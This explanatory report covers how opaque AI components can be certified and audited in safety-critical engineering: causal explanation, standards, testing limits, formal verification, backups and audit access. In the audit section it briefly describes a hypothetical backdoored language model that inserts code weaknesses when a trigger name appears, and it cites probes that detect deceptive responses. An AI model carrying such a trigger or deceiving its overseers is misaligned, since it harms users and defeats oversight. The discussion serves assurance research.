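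Pearl sorts questions into association, intervention and counterfactuals. Suppose the foundry X-rays 1,000 cracked castings, and its operators usually turn up the exposure for thick walls. The table shows how many cracks the casting classifier misses.

| | Normal exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin walls | 8 of 400 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Thick walls | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
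| All castings | 28 of 500 (5.6%) | 41 of 500 (8.2%) |

A question of association is whether misses are more common at high exposure, and they are. A question of intervention is what the miss rate would be if the foundry used high exposure for every casting. Half the castings have thin walls, so it would be the average of 1% and 10%, or 5.5%. With normal exposure for every casting, it would be 11%. High exposure therefore halves the misses, and looks harmful only because operators use it for the difficult castings. Wall thickness is a confounder because it influences both the exposure and the result. A counterfactual question concerns a single past case, such as whether the classifier would have caught a particular crack at a higher exposure.

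A structural causal model can answer all three kinds of question if it is correct. It has a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops, and an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and a random term for everything outside the model. For the castings, arrows would run from thickness to exposure, and from both to misses. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct influence on another. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) explain in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* how to calculate the effect of an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(exposure = high). The engineer replaces the equation for exposure with the value "high" and leaves the other equations unchanged.

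Priyadershi and colleagues argue that SHAP and Grad-CAM work at the level of association, so no improvement to them can answer a question about interventions. This is debatable for SHAP, because SHAP software intervenes on the classifier's input when it replaces part of an X-ray image with the reference image and runs the classifier again. But a hazard analysis needs to show both that an ageing X-ray tube makes the images darker and that a darker image lowers the score. SHAP can show only the second, because it does not intervene on the foundry.

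### Nineteen criteria and six kinds of method

Priyadershi and colleagues searched four publications for passages that call for explanatory evidence: the AMLAS guidance, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 (on hazards that arise without a malfunction) and ISO 26262 (on functional safety in cars). They derived 19 criteria from these passages, covering seven stages of a product's life. For hazard identification, for example, the evidence should contain a directed path from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour, give the size of the effect, control for confounders and list the triggering conditions. For incident investigation, it should show where the fault lies, separate the root cause from its symptoms, show whether the trigger was known or unknown, and help engineers update the safety case.

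They then scored six kinds of explanation method on each criterion. A method gets two points if its type of output inherently contains what the criterion requires, one if it does so partly, and none if it cannot. On the directed-path criterion, a structural causal model gets two points because its graph consists of arrows, a counterfactual gets one because it shows one path at a time, and SHAP gets none because its output is a ranked list without arrows.

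| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing (works back from an effect to its causes) | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Text trace (reasons that a driving model writes as it acts) | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues calculated the gap between the best score of the two causal methods and the best score of the four non-causal ones, as a share of the maximum score. Hazard identification has four criteria, worth eight points in total. The structural causal model got all eight and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual, got three, a gap of (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. The gap is 50% for both incident investigation and data management. The researchers conclude that causal methods are necessary at these three stages because the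 gap exceeds their 30% threshold. At the other four stages, a non-causal method does at least as well. SHAP is admissible for defining safety requirements and for verification, and text traces tie with structural causal models for monitoring a system in use.

Priyadershi and colleagues consulted two surveys of current research on explainable self-driving. One covered 84 papers and found that SHAP was the most common method. Structural causal models did not appear in either survey.

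The scores assess only the type of output, so a causal model with every arrow pointing the wrong way would still get full marks for containing a directed path. The researchers checked that their three verdicts hold if any single score changes by one point, but someone who read the standards differently would change several scores at once. A total change of three points would reduce the gap for hazard identification to 25%, below the threshold, and two points would be enough to bring the gap below it at each of the other two stages. One criterion, control for confounders, generalises from an advantage that ISO/PAS 8800 attributes to Bayesian networks, which are graphs of dependencies, so a method based on causal graphs was bound to do well on it.

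### The pilot on driving clips

The researchers tried three of the six methods on an NVIDIA driving system that plans a path from camera images and writes a short text with its action, target and reason. They made 39 altered versions of each of 1,996 real driving clips by brightening or darkening the images, adding noise, fog, motion blur or rain, or simulating a blocked sensor. They measured how far each alteration moved the planned path.

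An algorithm learned a structural causal model from these results. In all ten repetitions, it linked only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the path. With a less strict statistical threshold it also found fog, but it never found motion blur, rain or blocked sensors. A simple comparison of the altered clips with the originals showed that all seven alterations had an effect. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the missing links to their statistical test, which was too weak to detect smaller effects in sparse data.

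Diagnosis was less successful. A program correctly identified the alteration from its downstream effects in the system 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always named the most common alteration (30.8%).

SHAP did better than its score on the criteria might suggest. The researchers examined "silent failures", in which the end of the car's path moved by more than a metre but the system's written reasons stayed the same. SHAP ranked the responsible alteration among its top five features in 52.9% of them. In one of the other cases, the car was approaching a stop signal in an image with altered brightness, and its path shifted by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model's anomaly signal pointed to a symptom instead of the cause. However, SHAP was explaining a separate model that predicted the shift in the path, and that model accounted for only about 12%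 of the variation, so the result is weak evidence of how SHAP would perform on a good model.

Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a method can still be useful at a stage where it is inadmissible as the main evidence. SHAP or a simple comparison can suggest triggers, flag anomalies and help investigators decide where to look first. The researchers particularly recommend this use when the available causal model is weak, as theirs was.

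The comparison of altered and original clips is a controlled experiment, although the researchers call it correlational. They chose the alterations themselves and applied them to the same clips, so the comparison measures the effect of an intervention without needing a causal graph. It does not show the steps between the fog and the changed path, but it does show how large the effect is, which is one of the questions the researchers reserve for causal methods.

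All four researchers work for NVIDIA, and they scored the methods themselves. They acknowledge that several criteria formalise what a clause implies instead of what it states, and they call the pilot a sanity check, not a validation. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring, and have committed to downgrading any verdict the raters contest.

### What "cause and effect" means in a standard

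The case for causal methods depends heavily on how "causal evidence" is interpreted. Where a standard requires such evidence, Priyadershi and colleagues take it to mean Pearl's interventions and counterfactuals rather than a well-reasoned engineering account. They say that other readings would favour causal methods less.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives an example of what an engineering account can look like. In ISO 21448, a triggering condition such as bad weather activates a weakness in a component, and the resulting error contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe this as a basic cause-and-effect model and note that the standard gives no concrete method for finding weaknesses in a design. To find them, they mostly use established safety techniques. Engineers first apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to an intended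 behaviour, so that "braking" gives "no braking" and "less braking than needed". They then use an adapted fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of causes, to find which patterns of error in the AI component could produce that behaviour.

The patterns matter because a single error is often harmless. If an object detector misses a stopped car in one video frame, the vehicle can compensate by braking harder a moment later, but if the detector keeps missing the car, the vehicle will hit it. Unlike a heat map of one frame, the analysis produces an upper limit on how often each dangerous pattern may occur. A tester can check this limit, and a safety case can cite it.

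Koopmann and colleagues give the best argument for Pearl's approach. They worry that statistics about dangerous driving situations can lead to spurious conclusions, and that fault trees cannot handle the complexity of highly automated driving. Their main example is a slippery road. If a causal model shows that rain and frost reduce grip, engineers can forbid the vehicle to drive in heavy rain at or below freezing, and calculate how much this intervention reduces the danger. A rule to stay at least five metres from other road users might also reduce the average danger, but it would not help a car that skids on an empty icy road. Developers could not cite that rule in a safety case as evidence that they had dealt with slippery roads.

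This shows that causal models can improve a safety argument, but not that the standards require them. Priyadershi and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis as analysis techniques, which suggests they are optional. *CausalOps* (2023) likewise treats causal models as one of several methods for work under ISO 21448, and draws much of their content from existing hazard analyses. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), experts drew the causal graph because learning its structure from data was difficult. A graph made this way is an engineering account in formal notation, so the two readings differ less in practice than in theory.

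Assessors have had little time to settle this question. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 people from industry and research. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their companies mostly had no formal framework for following it. One participant described auditors under the older ISO 26262 as reasonable people who accept that a full safety case for each of thousands of software updates is impractical. Such auditors seem unlikely to require Pearl's causal mathematics.

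The engineering reading is therefore more plausible, but even then a heat map or ranking describes at most one link in a cause-and-effect chain, the one from the image to the classifier's output. The chain that led to the missed crack in the thick-walled pump housing was longer and probably began with the incorrect labels. Engineers can test this by retraining the classifier on corrected labels, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense and requires neither SHAP nor a structural causal model. So there is a gap between the type of evidence that explanation methods supply and the type that safety standards ask for, but ordinary hazard analysis and controlled experiments can close much of it.

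### What certification experts expect

People who work on certification had doubts about explanation methods before anyone scored them. In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in AI, explanation methods and certification. The experts thought explanations were helpful for developing safe AI but expected them to have only a limited effect on certification. Explanations can expose biases and failures in a model, but a certifier needs comprehensive and correct information about it.

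In *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber summarise these interviews and a study of how German companies document AI. The experts had found explanations useful for communicating with each other, but less so when the relationships in the data were unknown or too complex. This is a serious limitation, because an inspector most needs help when nobody knows what the model should be relying on. The experts also thought it difficult or impossible to judge objectively how good an explanation is. They had more hope for formal verification, which can guarantee properties of a model, and for models designed to make decisions transparently. Fresz and colleagues conclude that certification will rely mainly on analysing how developers built the system.

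Later work partly supports them. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and AI about the EU AI Act. Participants complained that the Act does not specify what counts as interpretable, and one called SHAP too technical for most end users. Several feared that companies would add superficial explanations just to satisfy the rules. Only eight of the 50 people contacted took part, so they may have had unusually strong views, and the interview questions drew partly on another paper by Fresz and colleagues. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) similarly argues that, without measures of quality, any explanation is currently acceptable.

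Other researchers are more optimistic. Vinuesa and colleagues suggest that explanations could become a route to formal certification in science and engineering, because experts can check whether a model relies on physically meaningful features. Their argument is most convincing where the physics is well understood, but the planted hospital tags showed that a map can highlight a feature the model does not rely on. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding explanations to the safety process of Britain's National Health Service. Developers would use them to find hazards, record the results in the hazard log, and later include explanations of individual predictions in the clinical safety case.

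The NHS proposal is compatible with what the experts told Fresz and colleagues if the explanations only add hazards to the log for engineers to test. Using explanations as evidence that the model is sound is riskier, because a sensible-looking map may then replace a test. Certifiers' decisions would be better evidence than interviews or proposals. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) describes a European project, SAFEXPLAIN, whose partners planned to obtain such judgements by having internal and independent certification experts review explainable deep-learning designs for cars, trains and spacecraft.

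### Scores against the EU AI Act

SHAP does much better when researchers compare explanation methods with legal requirements. Sovrano and colleagues used a five-point scale to rate ten widely used methods on seven properties, such as stability and level of detail. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised them. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each part of the EU AI Act calls for, and whether each was mandatory, preferable or partly required.

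SHAP ranked first for all three groups of duties, followed by Anchors and RuleSHAP. Anchors finds a short if-then rule that explains an output, and RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of such rules.

| Part of the AI Act | Purpose of the explanation | SHAP | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | Tell affected people how AI contributed to a decision about them | 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Help users interpret and oversee the system | 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 |
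| Article 11 and Annex IV | Document the system before sale | 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 |

Under the formula, SHAP scores 0.76 for technical documentation. Its ratings are 5, 5 and 3 for faithfulness, 4 and 4 for robustness, and 3 for level of detail. Dividing each rating by 5 and averaging within each group gives 0.87, 0.80 and 0.60, and the score is the average of these three. For other duties, properties that are only preferable or partly required count for less. A method gets no score if it does not suit the purpose. LIME, for instance, explains individual outputs, so it cannot document a whole system.

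Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but the ratings are the weaker part of the calculation. Lowering each of SHAP's two top ratings for faithfulness by one point would reduce its score for technical documentation to 0.71, below RuleSHAP's 0.73. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which SHAP often performed close to guessing, would justify a larger reduction. RuleSHAP's rating might then have to fall too, because RuleSHAP depends on SHAP values.

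The researchers say that the scores only compare the ten methods they rated and do not prove legal compliance. None of the ten was a structural causal model. They also define an explanation as an answer to a question that helps its audience understand, and argue that legal explanations need not be purely causal. This largely explains why SHAP can rank first here but fail nine of the 19 criteria that Priyadershi and colleagues derived from safety standards. A SHAP summary in the supplier's technical documentation could help a reader understand which features tend to influence the classifier, but the supplier would still need a hazard analysis to show how a cracked casting could end up in a pump.

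*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) also recommends methods such as SHAP, here to help clinicians question an AI system's predictions under the Act. It warns against "XAI-wash", the use of explanations to make an unsuitable system look acceptable. A supplier could do this by presenting a high compliance score as evidence about the classifier, when the score only rates the explanation method.

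## Can an AI component be approved if nobody can explain it?

Regulators already approve some AI components that nobody can explain. Medical-device regulators, for example, base their decisions mainly on performance tests and development documents. The certification experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed expected explanations to have only a limited effect. The dispute is about how much may depend on such a component. A test on 3,000 cracked castings can support a claim of fewer than one miss in a thousand, but no practical test can support the failure rates that aviation requires of its most critical functions. For those functions, a supplier needs evidence besides test results, and people disagree about whether that evidence has to be an explanation.

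### The case for performance

People took aspirin for more than 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that opaque decisions are common in medicine, including those made by doctors. Where nobody fully understands the causes, verifying that a method gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it does so. Insisting on an explanation can also do harm. If the most accurate classifier is opaque and a foundry chooses a less accurate one because inspectors can understand it, the foundry will ship more cracked housings.

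Some philosophers of science agree that researchers can establish a black box's reliability without understanding its inner workings (*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes the reasoning behind this view, which is that developers estimate a model's error rate in use from its error rate on test data, and this calculation is the same whether or not anyone can interpret the model.

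The comparison with medicines supports approving an AI component for specific uses and monitoring it afterwards, rather than relying on test results alone. Regulators approve a medicine for stated uses and keep watching for side effects, even though every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule and human bodies change slowly. A foundry, by contrast, can change its alloy or its X-ray tube overnight. A classifier's operational domain resembles the list of stated uses, but it protects people only if someone notices when a casting falls outside it.

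### The case for understanding

Vinuesa and colleagues call this approach "trust by performance" and want to replace it with "trust by understanding", which requires explanations as well as good results. Their main objection is that a test covers only the conditions somebody chose, so it does not show where the model stops being reliable or what would make it fail. Rare events, which often matter most for safety, are also scarce in training data. They compare explanation to a structural inspection, because an engineer must know why a bridge stands, and not only that it has stood so far, to judge whether it will bear a new load. They concede that a perfect model would need no explanation but consider such a model utopian.

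*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) supports them with a pair of models, one reliable and one compromised. Before deployment, the two match in accuracy and on the other checks of their predictions, but their accuracy differs once they are deployed. A check on their explanations tells them apart. The classifier that learned to reject a stamped mould number could pass testing in the same way if every cracked casting in the test set also carried the stamp. Testing it on a few cracked castings without the stamp would also reveal the fault, and an explanation is useful here because it can suggest which castings to add.

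Understanding the model is also not enough. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that reliability is how well predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model. Even if both are perfect, neither shows that the model works as the world does. Suppose a faithful explanation shows that the classifier relies on thin dark lines. This might reassure an inspector, who would need to know from radiography that a flat crack at right angles to the X-ray beam leaves almost no line.

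### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends using models that people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A separate explanation of an opaque model may be wrong, whereas a readable model's own calculation is the explanation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative. A certifier could therefore reasonably require the supplier to show that it tried to build a readable version, and how much accuracy that version lost.

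A readable model might have prevented the missed crack in the thick-walled housing. If it had contained a rule to ignore faint lines in walls over 30 mm, a foundry engineer could have read the rule and questioned it. Nobody could find the same pattern by reading a neural network's parameters.

Images make this approach harder. The foundry's old program had a readable rule about cracks longer than 2 mm, but something had to measure the crack first. One compromise is to let a network mark and measure each crack and leave the decision to a written rule. The network remains opaque, but an inspector can cut castings open and compare the real cracks with the network's measurements. The inspector learns more from this than from counting right and wrong decisions.

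It is still uncertain whether readable models are accurate enough for engineering. Rudin's suggested applications are in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. Vinuesa and colleagues write that black-box models outperform interpretable ones, but give no measurement to support this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports one relevant comparison from aviation, involving a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers had approximated the network with linear formulas, each covering a small range of positions and headings and allowing a margin of error. Verification tools proved that the network stayed within the margin in 59 of 60 cases and found an exception in the other. Simple formulas can therefore follow this network closely, but the result does not show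 whether the formulas or the network would steer better.

A foundry could test both kinds of model on the same castings, but it would need a lot of them. Suppose the readable model missed 12 cracks that the network caught, and the network missed 4 that the readable model caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly 8% of the time.

### How much testing can prove

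Statistical testing treats the component as a black box. The calculation for the 3,000 cracked castings works for any failure rate *p*. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough failure-free trials that a component with rate *p* would get through all *n* of them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

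*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001, the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 4,740.

If a component runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ failures an hour, its chance of running *T* hours without failure is e^(−λ*T*), which falls below 5% when *T* reaches about 3/λ. Showing, at that threshold, that the rate is no higher than one failure in a billion hours therefore requires about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

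*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines ways around this. One is to test faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a few hours of testing can cover centuries of use for a component that handles one input a day. But a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so the same tests run no faster than the system itself. Another way is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this to six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

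The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** Fifty X-rays of one casting do not count as 50 trials.
- **The test resembles real use.** If a tenth of the foundry's cracked castings have thick walls, so should a tenth of those in the test.
- **The failure rate stays constant.** A frozen model does not change, but an ageing X-ray tube can change its inputs.
- **Someone knows the right answers.** The labellers who overlooked faint cracks in thick walls did not.

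Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that this shifted the doubt to the accuracy of the simulator and of the method for judging which answers are right. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

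Testing is a good way to check whether the claimed miss rate holds for the foundry's own castings. It also answers the certifier's question about the whole operational domain, as far as the test castings represent that domain. It does not show the safety engineer what could cause a miss, or the accident investigator why one happened.

These limits apply to ordinary software too, which weakens the argument that opaque components need uniquely strong evidence. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the approach of DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, roughly as follows: the failure probability must be very low, nobody can prove that it is, and so certifiers accept some other, insufficient method. They also found little hard evidence of how much the recommended development practices reduce failures. But reviewers of ordinary software can at least gain some confidence by reading the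 code and tracing it to requirements. They lose that source of confidence with a neural network, and its failure probability is no easier to establish statistically.

### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody would think to test. Engineers write a property, such as "the classifier still rejects this casting if the image's brightness changes by up to 10%". A program then proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

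The best tools combine two techniques, which a two-neuron network can illustrate. Let *x* be the change in brightness, from −1 (the darkest allowed) to 1 (the brightest allowed). One neuron computes *a* = max(0, *x*), the other computes *b* = max(0, −*x*), and the score is 0.9 − 0.2*a* − 0.2*b*. The classifier rejects the casting if the score is above 0.6.

The first technique, bound propagation, calculates the range of each neuron. Here both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5. This bound is too low to prove a rejection, but it is also lower than the true minimum, because *a* and *b* can never both be 1. The second technique, branch and bound, splits the problem into cases. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0, and if *x* is positive, *b* is 0. The score is at least 0.7 in both cases, so the classifier provably rejects the casting at every brightness in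 the range. A real network may need a huge number of such splits.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property requires that the network not choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. When researchers first checked ten such properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

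The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the competition's networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
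| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its size, its type and how much the input may vary. Some of the VGGNet16 queries, for example, allowed only one pixel out of about 50,000 to change. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of 3,373 queries.

An auditor can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but has to trust the tool when it reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition's main track, and one from the winner. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries. Nobody contradicted these results, but the people who set the queries had removed cases with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. On other networks, ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers.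 The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Even a checked proof may not hold for the deployed network, because many tools assume exact arithmetic and the network rounds its numbers.

Networks that are easier to verify can be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list two versions of one image classifier, both trained to give the same answer when a picture changes slightly. The version trained for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 classified 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the version trained for up to 8 levels classified 57.2% correctly.

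A proof gives the certifier certainty about every input in a range, which testing cannot, but it doesn't show that the property was the right one to prove. For ACAS Xu, engineers can state a property in distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write down in pixels what every crack looks like, so a proof about the casting classifier normally concerns small changes to one known image. A verifier might have correctly proved, for example, that the classifier accepts the thick-walled housing at any brightness, even though the housing had a crack that the classifier missed.

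### Monitors and backups

Engineers can also limit the harm from an opaque component by adding a conventional part they understand. EASA allows for such measures, which it calls "safety risk mitigation". A monitor might check the classifier's input, for example by sending castings with unusually thick walls or badly exposed images to a human inspector. This monitor would not have caught the missed crack, because the housing's 35 mm wall was within the operational domain. A backup checks the result by other means. For example, the foundry could fill each accepted housing with water and raise the pressure above the housing's working level. This test would catch cracks that leak or burst, whatever they looked like on the X-ray, but it might miss a small crack that will grow over years of use.

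It is hard to work out how much safer two checks are than one. Suppose the classifier misses one crack in a thousand and a second check misses one in ten. If they fail independently, both miss one crack in 10,000. But if both tend to miss faint cracks in thick walls, the second check might miss every crack the first misses, and the combined rate would still be one in a thousand. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two classifiers trained on the same mislabelled images would probably fail together even more often.

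The foundry can test the combination directly, but would need about 30,000 cracked castings to support a claim of one miss in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini point to another possibility, in which one channel is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Whether it contains a fault does not vary from one input to the next, so the following limit holds even if the two channels find the same inputs difficult:

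P(both fail) ≤ P(network fails on an input) × P(backup contains a fault)

If the network fails on one input in a thousand and engineers are 99% sure that the backup has no faults, both will fail together on at most one input in 100,000. The 99% is a judgement that someone has to defend, and the backup must be able to handle every dangerous input by itself. This is realistic for a device that shuts down a machine when the pressure exceeds a limit, but much less plausible for a simple program that must never miss a crack in an X-ray image.

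With this arrangement, the safety engineer can say what happens when the component fails. The certifier also has a smaller part to examine by ordinary methods, which is probably the best reason to approve an opaque component for a critical task. However, the arrangement does not help an investigator find out why the network failed, and if the backup intervenes too often, people are tempted to disable it. The Volvo in the 2018 Uber crash had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its experimental system was driving.

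## How can engineers audit bought-in models, language models and AI design tools?

A foundry can test a bought-in classifier, or trace a missed crack back to the classifier's training labels, only as far as the supplier allows access. Language models are harder to audit because most buyers can only send text to the supplier's server and read the reply. Engineers also use AI tools that are not part of the product but produce something that is, such as a language model that drafts control software. An auditor then has to examine either the tool or everything it produces.

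### What each kind of access can answer

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box and white-box access to a model from "outside-the-box" access to information about it. They define white-box access to include retraining the model as well as examining its parameters and internal values. Outside-the-box access covers the data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

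| Access | Questions it can answer about the casting classifier | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the miss rate hold for our castings? Does painting over the mould number change the decision? | Failures that nobody thought to test for |
| White-box | What is the smallest change to this image that would hide the crack? Which neurons respond to the mould number? | Whether the labels were right |
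| Documentary | Who labelled the thick-walled castings, and under what instructions? How many models did the supplier train? | Whether the records match the model we received |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't test components separately. If the station's software crops a crack out of the image before the network receives it, the result looks like a mistake by the network. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to calculate which changes to an image would most lower the "cracked" score, instead of looking for them mostly by trial and error.

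*Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), written by a working auditor of algorithms, rejects most of this. It argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that whoever fixes the problem should find the cause. It also argues that auditors don't have to guess at inputs, because records show how the system treated real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the middle position that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and carries less risk than deeper access.

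The defence of black-box auditing is convincing for a system that has made thousands of decisions with known outcomes, but a certifier has to decide before that history exists. Even a long history would not have exposed the casting classifier's weakness in thick walls if the same labellers had judged the outcomes. White-box access might not have exposed it either. The inspector found the cause from the labelling instructions and the stored images, so a buyer who can negotiate only one thing beyond the right to query the model should probably ask for documents.

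### Claims that tests cannot settle

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues more narrowly that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model lacks some hidden property. Suppose a language model writes sound code but inserts a weakness whenever a certain company's name appears. If no test contains the name, the results will be the same as those of a model without the flaw, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

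Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks with the access outside evaluators normally get. They examined seven cases in detail and found none in which that access was enough for every claim. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, and they used judgement to decide what access an evaluator should have.

They accept that tests are often adequate for claims about bias, specified kinds of robustness and whether a model has a given ability. They also accept that testing works in aviation and medicine, partly because physics and chemistry limit what can happen. Most claims about the casting classifier can be tested adequately. Their argument matters more for a language model that can edit files and run programs, because such a model can do harm in many ways that nobody listed.

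One proposal is to supplement tests with three kinds of evidence from inside the model. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts some property of a response from the model's internal values. The second comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace some of those values and observe the effect. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would reproduce all three on secure hardware that keeps the model's parameters sealed, and would publish the result even if the attempt failed.

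In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of a language model's deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That accuracy would not be enough to monitor rare deception. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of them would flag about 95 deceptive responses and about 10,000 honest ones.

Engineers can therefore examine a model's internals only to answer narrow questions, and only with the supplier's help. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible on secure hardware for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they consider full patching not yet feasible for models above 405 billion. They also report that sparse autoencoders, another popular technique, have done worse than simple probes in several studies. They want three kinds of evidence to agree because they take seriously the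 objection that internal evidence could become as misleading as the tests it supplements.

### Trade secrets and security

Suppliers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies may take know-how from one to another, and supervising evaluators takes staff time.

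"Structured access" is a compromise in which the auditor examines the model through a controlled interface while the parameters stay on the supplier's servers. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. A foundry could use this arrangement to test a classifier it is not allowed to copy. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the supplier's site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing.

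These measures answer most of the secrecy objection, but they don't oblige suppliers to give access. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, before its release. A foundry has less bargaining power than those evaluators. EU law gives notified bodies some access to models, but a customer gets only the access in its contract. Before buying, the foundry therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to hand over labelling instructions and subgroup results, run the foundry's tests and give notice of changes.

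### When a tool needs qualification

Engineers have long relied on software tools they did not write, such as compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. Tool qualification is the process of justifying reliance on a tool whose output nobody fully checks. In aviation, the guidance is in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C.

Whether a tool needs qualification depends on how a team uses it. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two standards bodies, explains that a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Most projects don't qualify their compiler, because testing the finished software also checks what the compiler produced. EASA's September 2026 conference paper applies the same principle to AI. An AI tool may need no qualification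 if its output is fully and independently verified. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

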